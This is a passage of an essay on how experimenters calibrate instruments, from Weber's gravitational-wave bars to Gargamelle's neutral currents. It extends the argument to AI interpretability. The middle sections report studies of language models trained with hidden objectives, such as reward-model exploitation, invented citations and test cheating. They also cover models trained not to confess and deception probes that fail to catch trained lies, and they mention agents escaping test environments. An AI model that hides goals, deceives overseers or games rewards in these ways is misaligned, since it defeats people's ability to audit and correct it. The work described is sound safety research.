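|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 2.7 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.0064% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 0.0006 | 0.06% |

The table assumes that the bins fluctuate independently and contain only background. Its percentages include dips as well as bumps, so only about half of the 2.7 would look like new particles. Particle physicists now require five standard deviations for a discovery. A stricter threshold protects against chance fluctuations but not against a disconnected cable, which distorts every measurement the same way and can make a false result look more significant as data accumulate.

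### Why the strategies are reasonable

Franklin and the philosopher Colin Howson defended the strategies in 1988 by fitting them into Bayesian reasoning. To see how calibration fits, suppose a chemist thinks it 60 per cent likely that her spectrometer works. If it works, it shows a line in an unknown substance exactly when the line is real. If it is faulty, it shows the line half the time, whether or not the line is real. She sees the line. The probability of seeing it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the line is real and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

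Suppose she had tested the spectrometer on hydrogen first. A working spectrometer shows the Balmer series correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a faulty one 5 per cent. If hers passes the test, the probability that it works is 0.57 / 0.59, or about 97 per cent, and the likelihood ratio for the new line rises from 4 to 58.

Franklin and Howson also argued in 1984 that experiments based on different theories of the apparatus support a result more than repetitions of the same experiment do. Franklin says physicists use as many of these strategies as they conveniently can. He calls the strategies neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and does not offer them as a set of rules.

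### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, doubts that strategies like these can settle a real controversy. His main example is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But they can tell that a detector is good only if it gives the correct result, and they don't yet know whether the correct result is to detect waves or nothing. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress.

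The circle causes no trouble when everyone agrees on what success looks like. Collins also followed a physicist who struggled to build a TEA laser. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins admits that nobody was in doubt about whether such a laser was working, because a working one could vaporize concrete.

In the 1660s, Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle had no such test for their air pumps. Boyd recounts the story, drawing on the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer. Huygens filled a barometer with water from which he had removed the air, put it in his pump and found that the water did not fall as he pumped. He took this surprising result as the mark of a good pump. Boyle thought it more likely that Huygens's pump still contained air, and he suggested using a gauge, which could measure the remaining air without anyone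 first having to decide what the water should do.

Calibration seems to offer gravitational-wave physicists the same escape, because they can give the detector a pulse of known strength and see whether it responds. Collins replies that the pulse is only a surrogate for the signal they are looking for. In a passage quoted by Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, he says calibration assumes "near identity of effect" between the two. Physicists usually find this assumption too obvious to mention, but in a controversy they can dispute it.

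Collins concludes that scientists break the circle through negotiation influenced by their careers and interests. In his interviews, physicists judged one another's experiments partly by reputation, nationality, and the size and prestige of a university. Feiten points out that this does not show that they lacked scientific criteria, because people can use bad reasons even when good ones are available.

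### Weber's bars

Collins bases his argument largely on the work of Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland. Weber hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and insulated it from outside vibrations. A passing gravitational wave would make the bar vibrate very slightly, and crystals would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber compared the signals from a bar in Maryland and one at Argonne, near Chicago, and counted the peaks that occurred in both at once.

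Some peaks coincide by chance. To estimate how many, Weber's group shifted one record in time and counted again. A real wave would reach both bars at almost the same time, so only the unshifted records should show extra coincidences. In 1969 Weber claimed to detect about seven peaks a day. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts the rate at about a thousand times what physicists expected from general relativity.

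Six other experiments failed to detect the waves. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that Richard Garwin and James Levine of IBM had found nothing in 18 days, and Anthony Tyson of Bell Labs nothing in three months. Weber could still say that these detectors were poor or that the waves had died down. The IBM paper comparing its results with his, *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence Detections*, left the second possibility open.

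Garwin attacked Weber's analysis in a letter of December 1974, published with Weber's reply in Physics Today as *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found an error in Weber's computer program, which divided the data into records of 1,000 intervals of a tenth of a second. When one bar had a peak in the first or last interval of a record, the program matched it with the other bar's next peak, whenever that came, and counted the two as simultaneous. According to Garwin, this error had created nearly all the coincidences on one four-day tape.

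Weber answered that his group had corrected the error and still found eight events a day on that tape. In Physics Today's *More on gravity waves* (1975), he added that three independent scientists had checked the computing and that the excess was 5.7 standard deviations. He also said he had evidence from real-time counts and pen-and-ink records. Garwin replied that Weber had not published this evidence.

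Weber's group made another mistake that is harder to explain away. Weber had reported an excess of 2.6 standard deviations when he compared a Maryland bar with Douglass's in Rochester. His group had assumed that both clocks kept the same time, but one was on Eastern Daylight Time and the other on Greenwich Mean Time, four hours apart. To produce the excess, a wave would have had to take four hours to travel between the bars, a distance that light covers in a few thousandths of a second.

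So Weber had accidentally tested his method on records that could not share a signal, and he had found one anyway. The episode shows that a positive result from his procedure was weak evidence, but it does not prove that all his results were noise, because an excess or deficit of that size turns up by chance in about one comparison in a hundred. Weber replied that he had never claimed the Rochester result in a published paper, and that the corrected data showed an even larger excess.

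Levine used random numbers to show how selection could produce a far more impressive result. He divided two unrelated streams of numbers into 40 segments and tried three thresholds for a "peak" in each stream, which gave nine combinations per segment. For each segment, he kept the combination with the most coincidences. The total was 258 more than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of about six standard deviations.

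Small gains from this kind of selection add up quickly. If choosing the best of nine combinations gains one standard deviation per segment, 40 segments gain 40. The standard deviation of the total is only √40, or about 6.3, times that of one segment, so the excess is 40 / 6.3, again about six standard deviations. Weber denied that he had chosen thresholds this way. In 1976 he published results showing an excess over a wide range of thresholds, and Franklin finds no attempt to answer this defence in the papers that cited them.

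The critics also calibrated their bars with pulses of known energy and detected those pulses. Weber's analysis could not detect such pulses, whether he or the critics used it. Two numbers, x and y, describe the size and timing of a bar's vibration, and its energy is proportional to x² + y². The results differed because, to find a sudden change, Weber's program measured the change in energy, while the critics' program measured how far the point (x, y) moved in any direction.

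Suppose the bar is at (3, 0) and a short pulse moves it by one unit. If the pulse moves it to (4, 0), x² + y² rises from 9 to 16. If the pulse arrives at a different point in the vibration and moves it to (3, 1), x² + y² rises only to 10. Weber's program would register a change of 7 in the first case and 1 in the second, while the critics' program would register the same distance in both. The critics' program is therefore better at detecting short pulses, as Weber admitted.

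But Weber was finding more events with his own program. He inferred that real gravitational waves came in longer pulses whose frequency changed as they passed, which his program would detect more easily. As Collins's argument predicts, Weber changed his view of the waves instead of accepting that his method had failed the test.

### Franklin's reply

Franklin thinks the physics community rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They had tried Weber's analysis on their own data and found nothing, and Ronald Drever had looked specifically for longer pulses and found none. There is no rule that four errors discredit an experiment and three do not, but that doesn't make the decision unreasonable. Levine, who took part in the dispute, reaches a similar verdict in *Early Gravity-Wave Detection Experiments,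 1960-1975* (2004), where he blames Weber's "extremely hands-on data-analysis procedures".

Collins says that he never called Weber's critics irrational. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), he argues that the evidence was ambiguous, and that the dispute ended around 1975 because Garwin published a forthright negative interpretation and others followed. He may be right about how the dispute ended, but the errors listed in Garwin's forceful letter could also have been good reasons for physicists to change their minds when they did. Physicists have since detected gravitational waves with LIGO, a different kind of instrument, but that does not show that Weber's bars had responded to them.

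Franklin also considers the case unusual. In most experiments, he says, the surrogate is clearly adequate, and where it is doubtful, physicists work hard to defend it. Giacomo Morpurgo's search for quarks shows how existing knowledge can help. He was looking for charges of one third or two thirds of the electron's. At first his apparatus showed a continuous spread of charges, but after he moved two metal plates farther apart, it showed only whole multiples of the electron's charge.

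The sociologist Andrew Pickering concluded that Morpurgo had adjusted his apparatus and his account of it until they fitted a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin answers that Millikan and others had already shown that charge comes in fixed units, so the apparatus had failed a check when it produced a continuous spread of charges. Charge also comes in steps under both theories Morpurgo was testing, so he could reject the continuous spread without favouring either. Getting whole multiples of the unit was a weaker test, since an apparatus that could not detect thirds of a unit would also have passed it.

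### What a surrogate has to share with the target

Part of Collins's argument still holds. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) argues that Weber could have defended himself for longer by rejecting the critics' electrostatic pulses as a calibration test. One researcher did object that pushing on one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar. He tried to calibrate his own detector with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins adds that Weber could have rejected this test too, because the gravity of a nearby moving object is not a travelling wave.

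Any surrogate will differ from the target in some way, so physicists can require only that it resemble the target in the respects to which the instrument responds. Weber's crystals registered only the bar's vibration. If a push on the end of the bar and a passing wave produced the same vibration, the difference between them would not affect the crystals' output or anything later in the analysis. The length of a pulse did matter, because the programs looked for changes over time. A test with short pulses was therefore little evidence of how well a detector would find long ones.

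Physicists also could not use the pulses to measure how strongly a wave makes a bar vibrate. They had to calculate this from theory, and Weber suggested in 1970 that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal, making the bar far more sensitive than calculated. Drever's group tested this idea by giving their bar pulses too small to detect, and in two months none became detectable. They also sent in trains of five equal pulses, expecting the early ones to use up any stored energy and leave less for the last, but saw no significant change in pulse height. These results were evidence that the bar did not amplify pulses, though a determined defender of Weber's idea could still say that only real waves release the energy.

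But this gap in the calibration matters less when physicists compare two detectors. If waves make all aluminium bars vibrate more than theory predicts, the effect is as large in the critics' bars as in Weber's, provided the bars are alike. Weber objected that IBM's first bar had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working one. Kafka and Schnupp made their experiment as similar to Weber's as possible. They analysed their data with both the critics' method and a close approximation to Weber's, and in 1978 reported no sign of waves with either.

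In the same Bayesian example, doubt about the surrogate makes calibration less useful. The chemist's successful test on hydrogen raised the likelihood ratio for her new line from 4 to 58. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that reading hydrogen correctly has no bearing on whether the spectrometer can read the unknown substance. The probability that it works for that substance is then 0.7 × 0.966 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 86 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 13. Calibration still helps, but repeating the hydrogen test will not remove the doubt. To do that, she has to test a known substance that is more like the unknown one.

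To choose a substance for calibration, an experimenter has to rely on earlier measurements and on some theory of the instrument. Boyd accepts that calibration always depends on earlier procedures, but argues that it need not be circular, because the test uses a signal other than the one the experimenter is looking for. Scientists stop this chain of dependence by adopting assumptions provisionally, and revise them if later results conflict with them.

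## Calibrating interpretability tools on networks whose contents are known

A chemist can calibrate a spectrometer with hydrogen because others have already measured its spectral lines. Nobody has measured the contents of a large language model, so interpretability researchers have to make their own reference samples. They build or train a network to contain something specific, then check whether the tool finds it. The planted content is a surrogate in Collins's sense, and finding it counts as evidence that the tool works on ordinary content only if the two are similar in the ways that affect the tool.

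### Networks built around a known circuit

Researchers can be most certain how a network works when they specify its computation themselves instead of training it. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. Suppose the program computes, at each position in a text, what share of the letters so far are x. One component writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages those numbers up to the current position. After "a x x b" the result is 0.5. A method for finding circuits should return those two components, and anything else it returns is an artifact of the method.

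Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret because the compiler gives each variable its own directions, so there is no superposition. InterpBench, a collection published by Rohan Gupta and colleagues in 2024, provides more realistic cases. Its networks learn their weights, but the training makes them implement a circuit that the researchers chose beforehand. The researchers patch a component's activation from one run into another and train the network to give the answer that the intended program would give after the same swap. They also penalise any change in the output when they patch a component outside the circuit. This training does not particularly encourage backup heads like those in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, so a tool can pass on these networks even if self-repair would make its results misleading in others.

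A tool's failure on an easy specimen, such as a compiled network, is more informative than its success. Suppose a good tool passes a test on compiled networks 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 60 per cent. A pass multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while a failure multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.40, or one eighth.

Researchers can also generate activations from made-up features, without using a network, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with their 20 features in a plane. They can then check whether an SAE recovers the features, but not whether real networks arrange features that way.

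### Language models with planted behaviours

Anthropic planted something closer to what safety researchers worry about. In a 2025 auditing study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in the models that score answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective examined the model, and three found it. Those three could inspect the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. SAEs were among several tools the teams used, so the result doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

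Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or fictional documents describing it, and used two methods of training the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the human teams and investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct.

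With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time, the baseline for every other tool. In the most successful tool, a helper model wrote many openings of plain text and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent without looking inside the network. SAEs helped little on any type of target. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because steered models reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

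SAEs did help in some cases. The investigator discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench therefore calibrates a tool together with its user, and a better investigator might learn more from the same readings.

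How the researchers trained the model mattered at least as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Tools that use activations did slightly worse than chat alone on the models with stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best imitates a future model that hides something. Even their hardest models may be too easy, because brief extra training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a network's activations, whereas a behaviour that emerged in ordinary training might be more spread out.

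### What deception probes learn from their labels

A company could run a probe for deception on every conversation at little cost, but training one requires activations that researchers can label honest or deceptive. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got these activations by placing the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so the label depended only on the instruction.

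An earlier study reported that its deception probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe judged a response by its average score over tokens, but the code had set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses.

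Even a correct threshold doesn't show what the probe detects. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models answer factual questions as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and 13 other characters with false beliefs. They compared these answers with the true ones the models gave as ordinary assistants. A probe could pass this test by recognising the character's prompt, so the researchers repeated the test with both answers placed after that prompt. In another test, they told the model to answer in square brackets and had the probe compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets, so the correct answer always broke an instruction.

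The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random true answer as more honest than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the two backwards gets 0.

| Source of the probe's training labels | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
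| Role-play with a motive to lie or be truthful | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts, some with instructions to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four rows are earlier probes, and much of what they learned seems to be whether the model is following instructions. The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, who designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. They expect to find more confounders. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all their tests for known confounders, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

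Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, interpret the influence of instructions more favourably. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in their probes' performance, and they conclude that the pairs capture the intent to deceive. But we would also expect the choice to matter a great deal if the probes tracked the instructions themselves. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames narrow training data, and reports AUROCs of about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles for probes trained on a wider range of styles. However, training on more styles would not help separate truth from obedience if the two still coincided in every style.

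Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why with a simple game. The prompt tells a model that a flag is set to 0 or 1, and instructs it to report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. A researcher trains a probe for the true value on conversations with allies. In all of them the true value is also the prescribed answer, so the same labels could be used to train a probe for either. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for detecting the true value has an AUROC of 1 − a for detecting the prescribed answer.

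In a version of Gemma 2 that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable, and the first probe's low score did not show that the model had erased or hidden it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, however, and it may only have read a copy of the flag's value retained from the prompt. More testing on allies would not have revealed the first probe's failure. In an experiment with Llama 3.1, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986.

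### The shortage of confirmed lies

It isn't clear that a deception probe should react to a model role-playing a flat-earther, since an actor who says something false isn't deceiving anyone. To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need cases in which a model is certainly trying to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such cases, because labelling a response deceptive means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and there is usually a simpler explanation for the model's behavior.

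A model can say something false without trying to deceive anyone. It may be acting on reflex, as a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing the same. A model may also be writing fiction. One benchmark casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a motive to hide a security breach from the President, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its own posture. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had so much trouble persuading it otherwise that it may have believed its false statements about itself.

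Researchers can look for a plan to deceive in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This gives clearer labels, but it misses deception that the model does not write down, which is where a probe would be most useful. Real incidents may provide more natural examples. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) points to recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and trying to mislead people, though researchers would still have to establish what the model believed in each case.

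Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to produce models that lie about something they have been shown to believe. They surveyed seven families of models that other groups had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence for most of them that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own. Some, for example, treated the user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases in which the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning, and tested some of the models on unrelated tasks, such as translating into French a sentence whose verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models acted on the planted gender in 78 per cent of such tests.

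The probes did much worse on these trained lies than on lies that a prompt had asked for. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and a "Did you lie?" probe from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the cases. They acknowledge a circularity that resembles Collins's regress. They can test a detector only on lies that they can already identify by some other means, because otherwise they can't prove that the model is lying.

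Hollinsworth and colleagues report far better results. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations in which the text itself settles whether a statement is false, for instance because a tool's output contradicts it. Their most powerful probe reads many layers and tokens at once. They tested it on two models, one with a hidden goal and one without, that both denied having the goal. With the written reasoning removed, nobody could have told the lies from the honest denials by reading the transcripts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

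Probes therefore do not always perform poorly on trained lies. However, training a model to have a goal also trains it on the goal's subject matter, so the probe may be reacting to a familiar subject instead of a lie. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the probe on a third model that had learned just as much about the goal, but as some other system's goal. A probe's score also applies only to networks that nobody has trained to evade it, because such training may make a network unlike those used to test the probe.

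### Known answers inside an ordinary measurement

Researchers can also build a known answer into the measurement itself, as chemists did when they looked for the spectrum of the oil in their paste. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements from one research programme on how models refuse requests and represent moral content. All six returned plausible but misleading numbers.

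In one case, the programme tested whether the direction for refusing a request lay inside a "moral" subspace, spanned by three directions taken from texts with moral content. It measured the share of a direction's length that fell inside the subspace, from 0 to 1. The known cases, moral directions left out when the subspace was built, should have scored high. At the last token before the open model OLMo 3 begins its answer, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. That was no better than chance, since one in twenty random directions with the same spread as the activations scored above 0.557. A low score for refusal would therefore not have shown that refusal lay outside the subspace.

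If activations vary equally in n dimensions, a random direction has about √(3/n) of its length inside a three-dimensional subspace. At this token the activations effectively varied in only about 15 dimensions, so a random direction would score about √(3/15), or 0.45. A score of 0.4 would stand out if the activations varied equally in 4,000 dimensions, where a random direction would score about 0.03.

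In another case, the programme calculated how much each component of the same model contributed to the refusal direction. The contributions should add up to a total that researchers can read directly from the network, but their sum was 3.05 times that total. The calculation had omitted a step in which this model rescales each block's output before adding it to the rest. Once the programme included the step, the ratio was 0.9999. An automatic check had passed the original result because it required only that the ratio be at least 0.90. The check now also rejects ratios above 1.10.

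These checks take little effort and are worth trying elsewhere, but so far the evidence for them comes from one programme. Each failure appeared in only one or two of the programme's four models, and the list can include only failures that somebody noticed. Reblitz-Richardson adds that the checks did not catch another error, which was found in a fresh rereading after it had been published in a paper.

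### Whether a theory of networks could vouch for a reading

Two of Franklin's strategies rely on theory, either of the instrument or of the phenomenon. Theory of the instrument is in one sense complete here, because probes and networks are arithmetic and anyone can work out what each step does. That knowledge explained the factor of 3.05, but a researcher cannot use it to determine what a direction means. To get from an SAE's output to a claim about features, she also has to assume that features are straight directions, which is a hypothesis about the network rather than the instrument.

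Theory of the phenomenon is even weaker. Physicists predicted the W boson's mass before they found the particle, but nobody can calculate in advance which layer of a model will represent a lie, or how strongly. In 2026, Kumar was still testing four rival hypotheses: that deception is a single direction, a subspace of several dimensions, a cone, or a by-product of entropy (a measure of uncertainty). A compiled network is the exception because its program specifies what every component does, so a reading that contradicts the program is wrong.

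Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a similar gap for scientists who use neural networks to study nature. A network can predict a phenomenon perfectly, and an explanation can describe the network perfectly, even if the way the network makes its predictions has nothing to do with how the phenomenon works. More accuracy does not close this gap, so scientists need outside support, such as an independent theory, an experiment on the phenomenon or evidence from systems whose structure they already know. Likewise, a probe that has separated lies from honest answers in every test so far may be responding to something that only accompanies lying. Without a theory of how networks lie, researchers have to keep looking for cases in which that feature appears without lying, or lying appears without it.

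## How physicists excluded backgrounds and ended experiments

A probe that reacts to something that merely accompanies lying has what physicists would call a background problem. Galison argues in *How Experiments End* (1987) that dealing with backgrounds is the central work of an experiment. Mayo (1994) quotes a passage in which he says that experimenters want local methods to remove or measure backgrounds, find where they are losing the signal, and correct systematic errors, and that they are not mainly concerned with "global changes of world view".

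Experimenters can't rule out every imaginable background, so at some point they have to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galison holds that they stop when they believe their result "will stand up in court". One of his main examples is the discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973 and 1974, which he had already described in the article *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (1983). Two groups made the discovery with detectors they had designed for other purposes, and at first both thought the evidence was probably a mistake.

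### A collision without a muon

Neutrinos have no electric charge and interact with matter almost only through the weak force, which also causes some kinds of radioactivity. Until the 1970s, most physicists believed that when a neutrino in a beam like those at CERN struck a nucleus, it always turned into a muon, a charged particle like a heavy electron. They called this interaction a charged current. In a neutral current, the neutrino bounces off the nucleus and remains a neutrino.

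Physicists had good evidence against neutral currents. Some decays of particles called kaons would have required them, and experiments had shown that certain of these decays happened less than one time in a million. A CERN experiment also reported in 1964 that neutrinos bounced off protons at most 3 per cent as often as the corresponding charged-current collision occurred. A member of the group admits in CERN Courier's *Neutral currents* (2003) that this limit was wrong because of a book-keeping error. The accepted figure is about 12 per cent. A graduate student found the mistake by 1965, but the group didn't publish a correction until 1970, partly because few people seemed interested.

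Physicists planning the experiments for Gargamelle, a new detector at CERN, put neutral currents eighth on their list. That changed after 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft proved that a theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, which predicted neutral currents, was mathematically sound. Theorists then urged both groups to look for these currents.

Gargamelle was a bubble chamber, a tank about five metres long that held liquid freon on the verge of boiling. Charged particles left trails of bubbles, which cameras photographed. A neutrino left no trail, so a charged-current event looked like a spray of tracks with no track leading into it. One track was the muon's, a smooth curve that usually ran out of the chamber. The others belonged to hadrons, which are particles such as protons and pions that soon collide with nuclei or stop. A neutral-current event looked the same but had no muon track.

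A neutron could produce the same picture. Like a neutrino, it has no charge, so it could enter the chamber unseen, strike a nucleus and release hadrons without a muon. The neutrino beam created these neutrons by striking the magnets, floor and shielding around the chamber, so the physicists could not turn off the background without turning off the signal. When they first saw energetic events without muons, they suspected neutrons.

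### Counting neutrons nobody could see

In *Observation of Neutrino-Like Interactions Without Muon or Electron*, Hasert, Kabe and colleagues (1973) counted an event as a neutral-current candidate only if none of its tracks could be a muon's. They also required the hadrons to have a total energy above 1 GeV, because neutrons tended to have less. They applied the same minimum to the hadrons in charged-current events, ignoring the muon, so that they could compare the two kinds fairly.

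| | Neutrino beam | Antineutrino beam |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83,000 | 207,000 |
| Neutral-current candidates | 102 | 64 |
| Charged-current events | 428 | 148 |
| Neutron collisions with a visible source | 15 | 12 |
| Candidates per charged-current event | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The neutron collisions in the table are known as associated events. In each one, a neutrino struck a nucleus inside the chamber and produced a muon, which identified the collision. The collision also released a neutron, and the same photograph shows where it struck another nucleus. The physicists could see where these neutrons came from and used them to estimate how many other neutrons had entered from outside.

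CERN Courier gives a simple version of the calculation, in which every particle travels along the beam. Physicists measure the thickness of a material in grams per square centimetre, which takes its density into account. Neutrons entering the front of the chamber come mostly from the last 300 units of shielding, because those from further back rarely get through. Associated events can begin anywhere in the chamber's 600 units, except roughly the last 135, where a neutron would usually escape before colliding. The ratio of background neutrons B to associated events AS is therefore about

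B / AS = 300 / (600 − 135) ≈ 0.65.

A detailed computer simulation gave a ratio of 0.7. The 15 associated events in the neutrino beam therefore implied that neutrons caused about 10 or 11 of the 102 candidates (0.7 × 15). For neutrons to explain all the candidates, the ratio would have to be 102 / 15 = 6.8, nearly ten times the estimate.

The group also had a simpler argument that did not require tracing neutrons through the shielding. Suppose neutrons are equally common in the chamber and its surroundings, so that as many enter as leave. If a neutron released in the chamber has a probability p of colliding there, then a share p of all neutron collisions in the chamber have a visible source and a share 1 − p do not. This gives

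B / AS = (1 − p) / p.

A ratio of 6.8 would require p to be about 0.13. Nearly seven out of eight neutrons would then have to escape without colliding, although they typically travelled only about 70 centimetres in the liquid. Galison reports that many of the experimenters found this argument especially convincing.

The positions of the events provided another check. Neutrons entering from the front should become rarer along the chamber. They travel an average of 70 centimetres before colliding, so only about 5 per cent would get 2.1 metres without a collision. Neutrinos interact so rarely that they are about as common at the back as at the front. The candidates were spread evenly along the chamber, like the charged-current events.

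This seemed decisive until the collaboration met in March 1973. In *The discovery of weak neutral currents*, Dieter Haidt, a member of the group, recalls two objections. The beam was wider than the chamber, so it released neutrons in the magnets on either side, and neutrons entering from the sides would be spread evenly too. Energetic neutrons could also knock out more neutrons, and such a cascade would reach much farther than a single neutron. Haidt concluded that the even spread was not enough and that the group had to calculate the number of background neutrons. CERN Courier gives less weight to the objection about the sides, because most neutrons above the energy limit did enter from the front. The group published both arguments.

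Hasert and colleagues also ruled out smaller backgrounds. Cosmic rays come mostly from above, but the candidates showed no significant up-down difference, and 15,000 photographs taken to record cosmic rays contained no matching event. Stray particles from the accelerator should have produced equal rates in the two beams, but candidates were four times as common per photograph in the neutrino beam. After the corrections, the ratio of neutral-current to charged-current events was 0.21 ± 0.03 for neutrinos and 0.45 ± 0.09 for antineutrinos.

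Even then, the paper mentioned possible explanations other than neutral currents, including unknown penetrating particles and heavy particles that decayed mainly into hadrons. The group had strong evidence that neutrons could not account for most of the events, but that evidence did not establish what caused them.

### Why the Gargamelle group published

Galison finds no single moment of discovery. Some members of the group trusted the simulation, and others trusted the positions of the events or the simple argument about neutrons entering and leaving. A photograph of a single electron, apparently struck by a neutrino, had also encouraged the group. André Lagarrigue, who led the collaboration, kept suggesting new backgrounds, almost every day as one colleague remembered it.

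Competition helped end the discussion. In July 1973 Carlo Rubbia, who worked at both CERN and Fermilab near Chicago, let others know that his Fermilab group was close to publishing. According to many participants, this news was decisive. At least one member of the Gargamelle group, Donald Cundy, still didn't find the paper convincing enough.

Critics soon said that neutrons had produced Gargamelle's candidate events. They particularly doubted the calculation of how far cascades carried neutrons through the shielding. The group's best estimate was 2.5 times the distance a neutron travelled between collisions. If the true figure had been more than 10, neutrons could have explained all the candidates.

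In November and December, the group tested the calculation by firing protons of four known energies into the chamber. Protons take part in the same cascades as neutrons, but they leave tracks, so the physicists could follow a cascade from its beginning. They adapted their program to protons and predicted the outcome before analysing the photographs. The results agreed well with the predictions. In Collins's terms, the protons were a surrogate for the neutrons, and they resembled neutrons in the respect that critics had questioned.

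### The trigger and the steel plate

In the Fermilab detector, neutrinos struck a target of liquid scintillator, which gave off light in proportion to the energy of the hadrons. A thick layer of iron behind the target stopped hadrons but let muons through to a second set of detectors. The equipment recorded an event only when an electronic trigger fired, and the original trigger was designed to fire only if a muon reached the second set of detectors. Neutral-current events have no muon, so the experimenters could have run the detector for years without recording any of these events. Weinberg persuaded Rubbia that the search was worthwhile, and Larry Sulak, a young physicist at Harvard, built a trigger that also responded to hadron energy alone.

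The main background here was muons that left the target at a wide angle and missed the second part of the detector, which made charged-current events look neutral. When events without muons appeared, the group first thought it was losing muons. A computer simulation indicated that lost muons could not explain them all, and the first draft of the group's paper gave a ratio of 0.42 ± 0.08. With new data, the group lowered the ratio to 0.29 ± 0.09.

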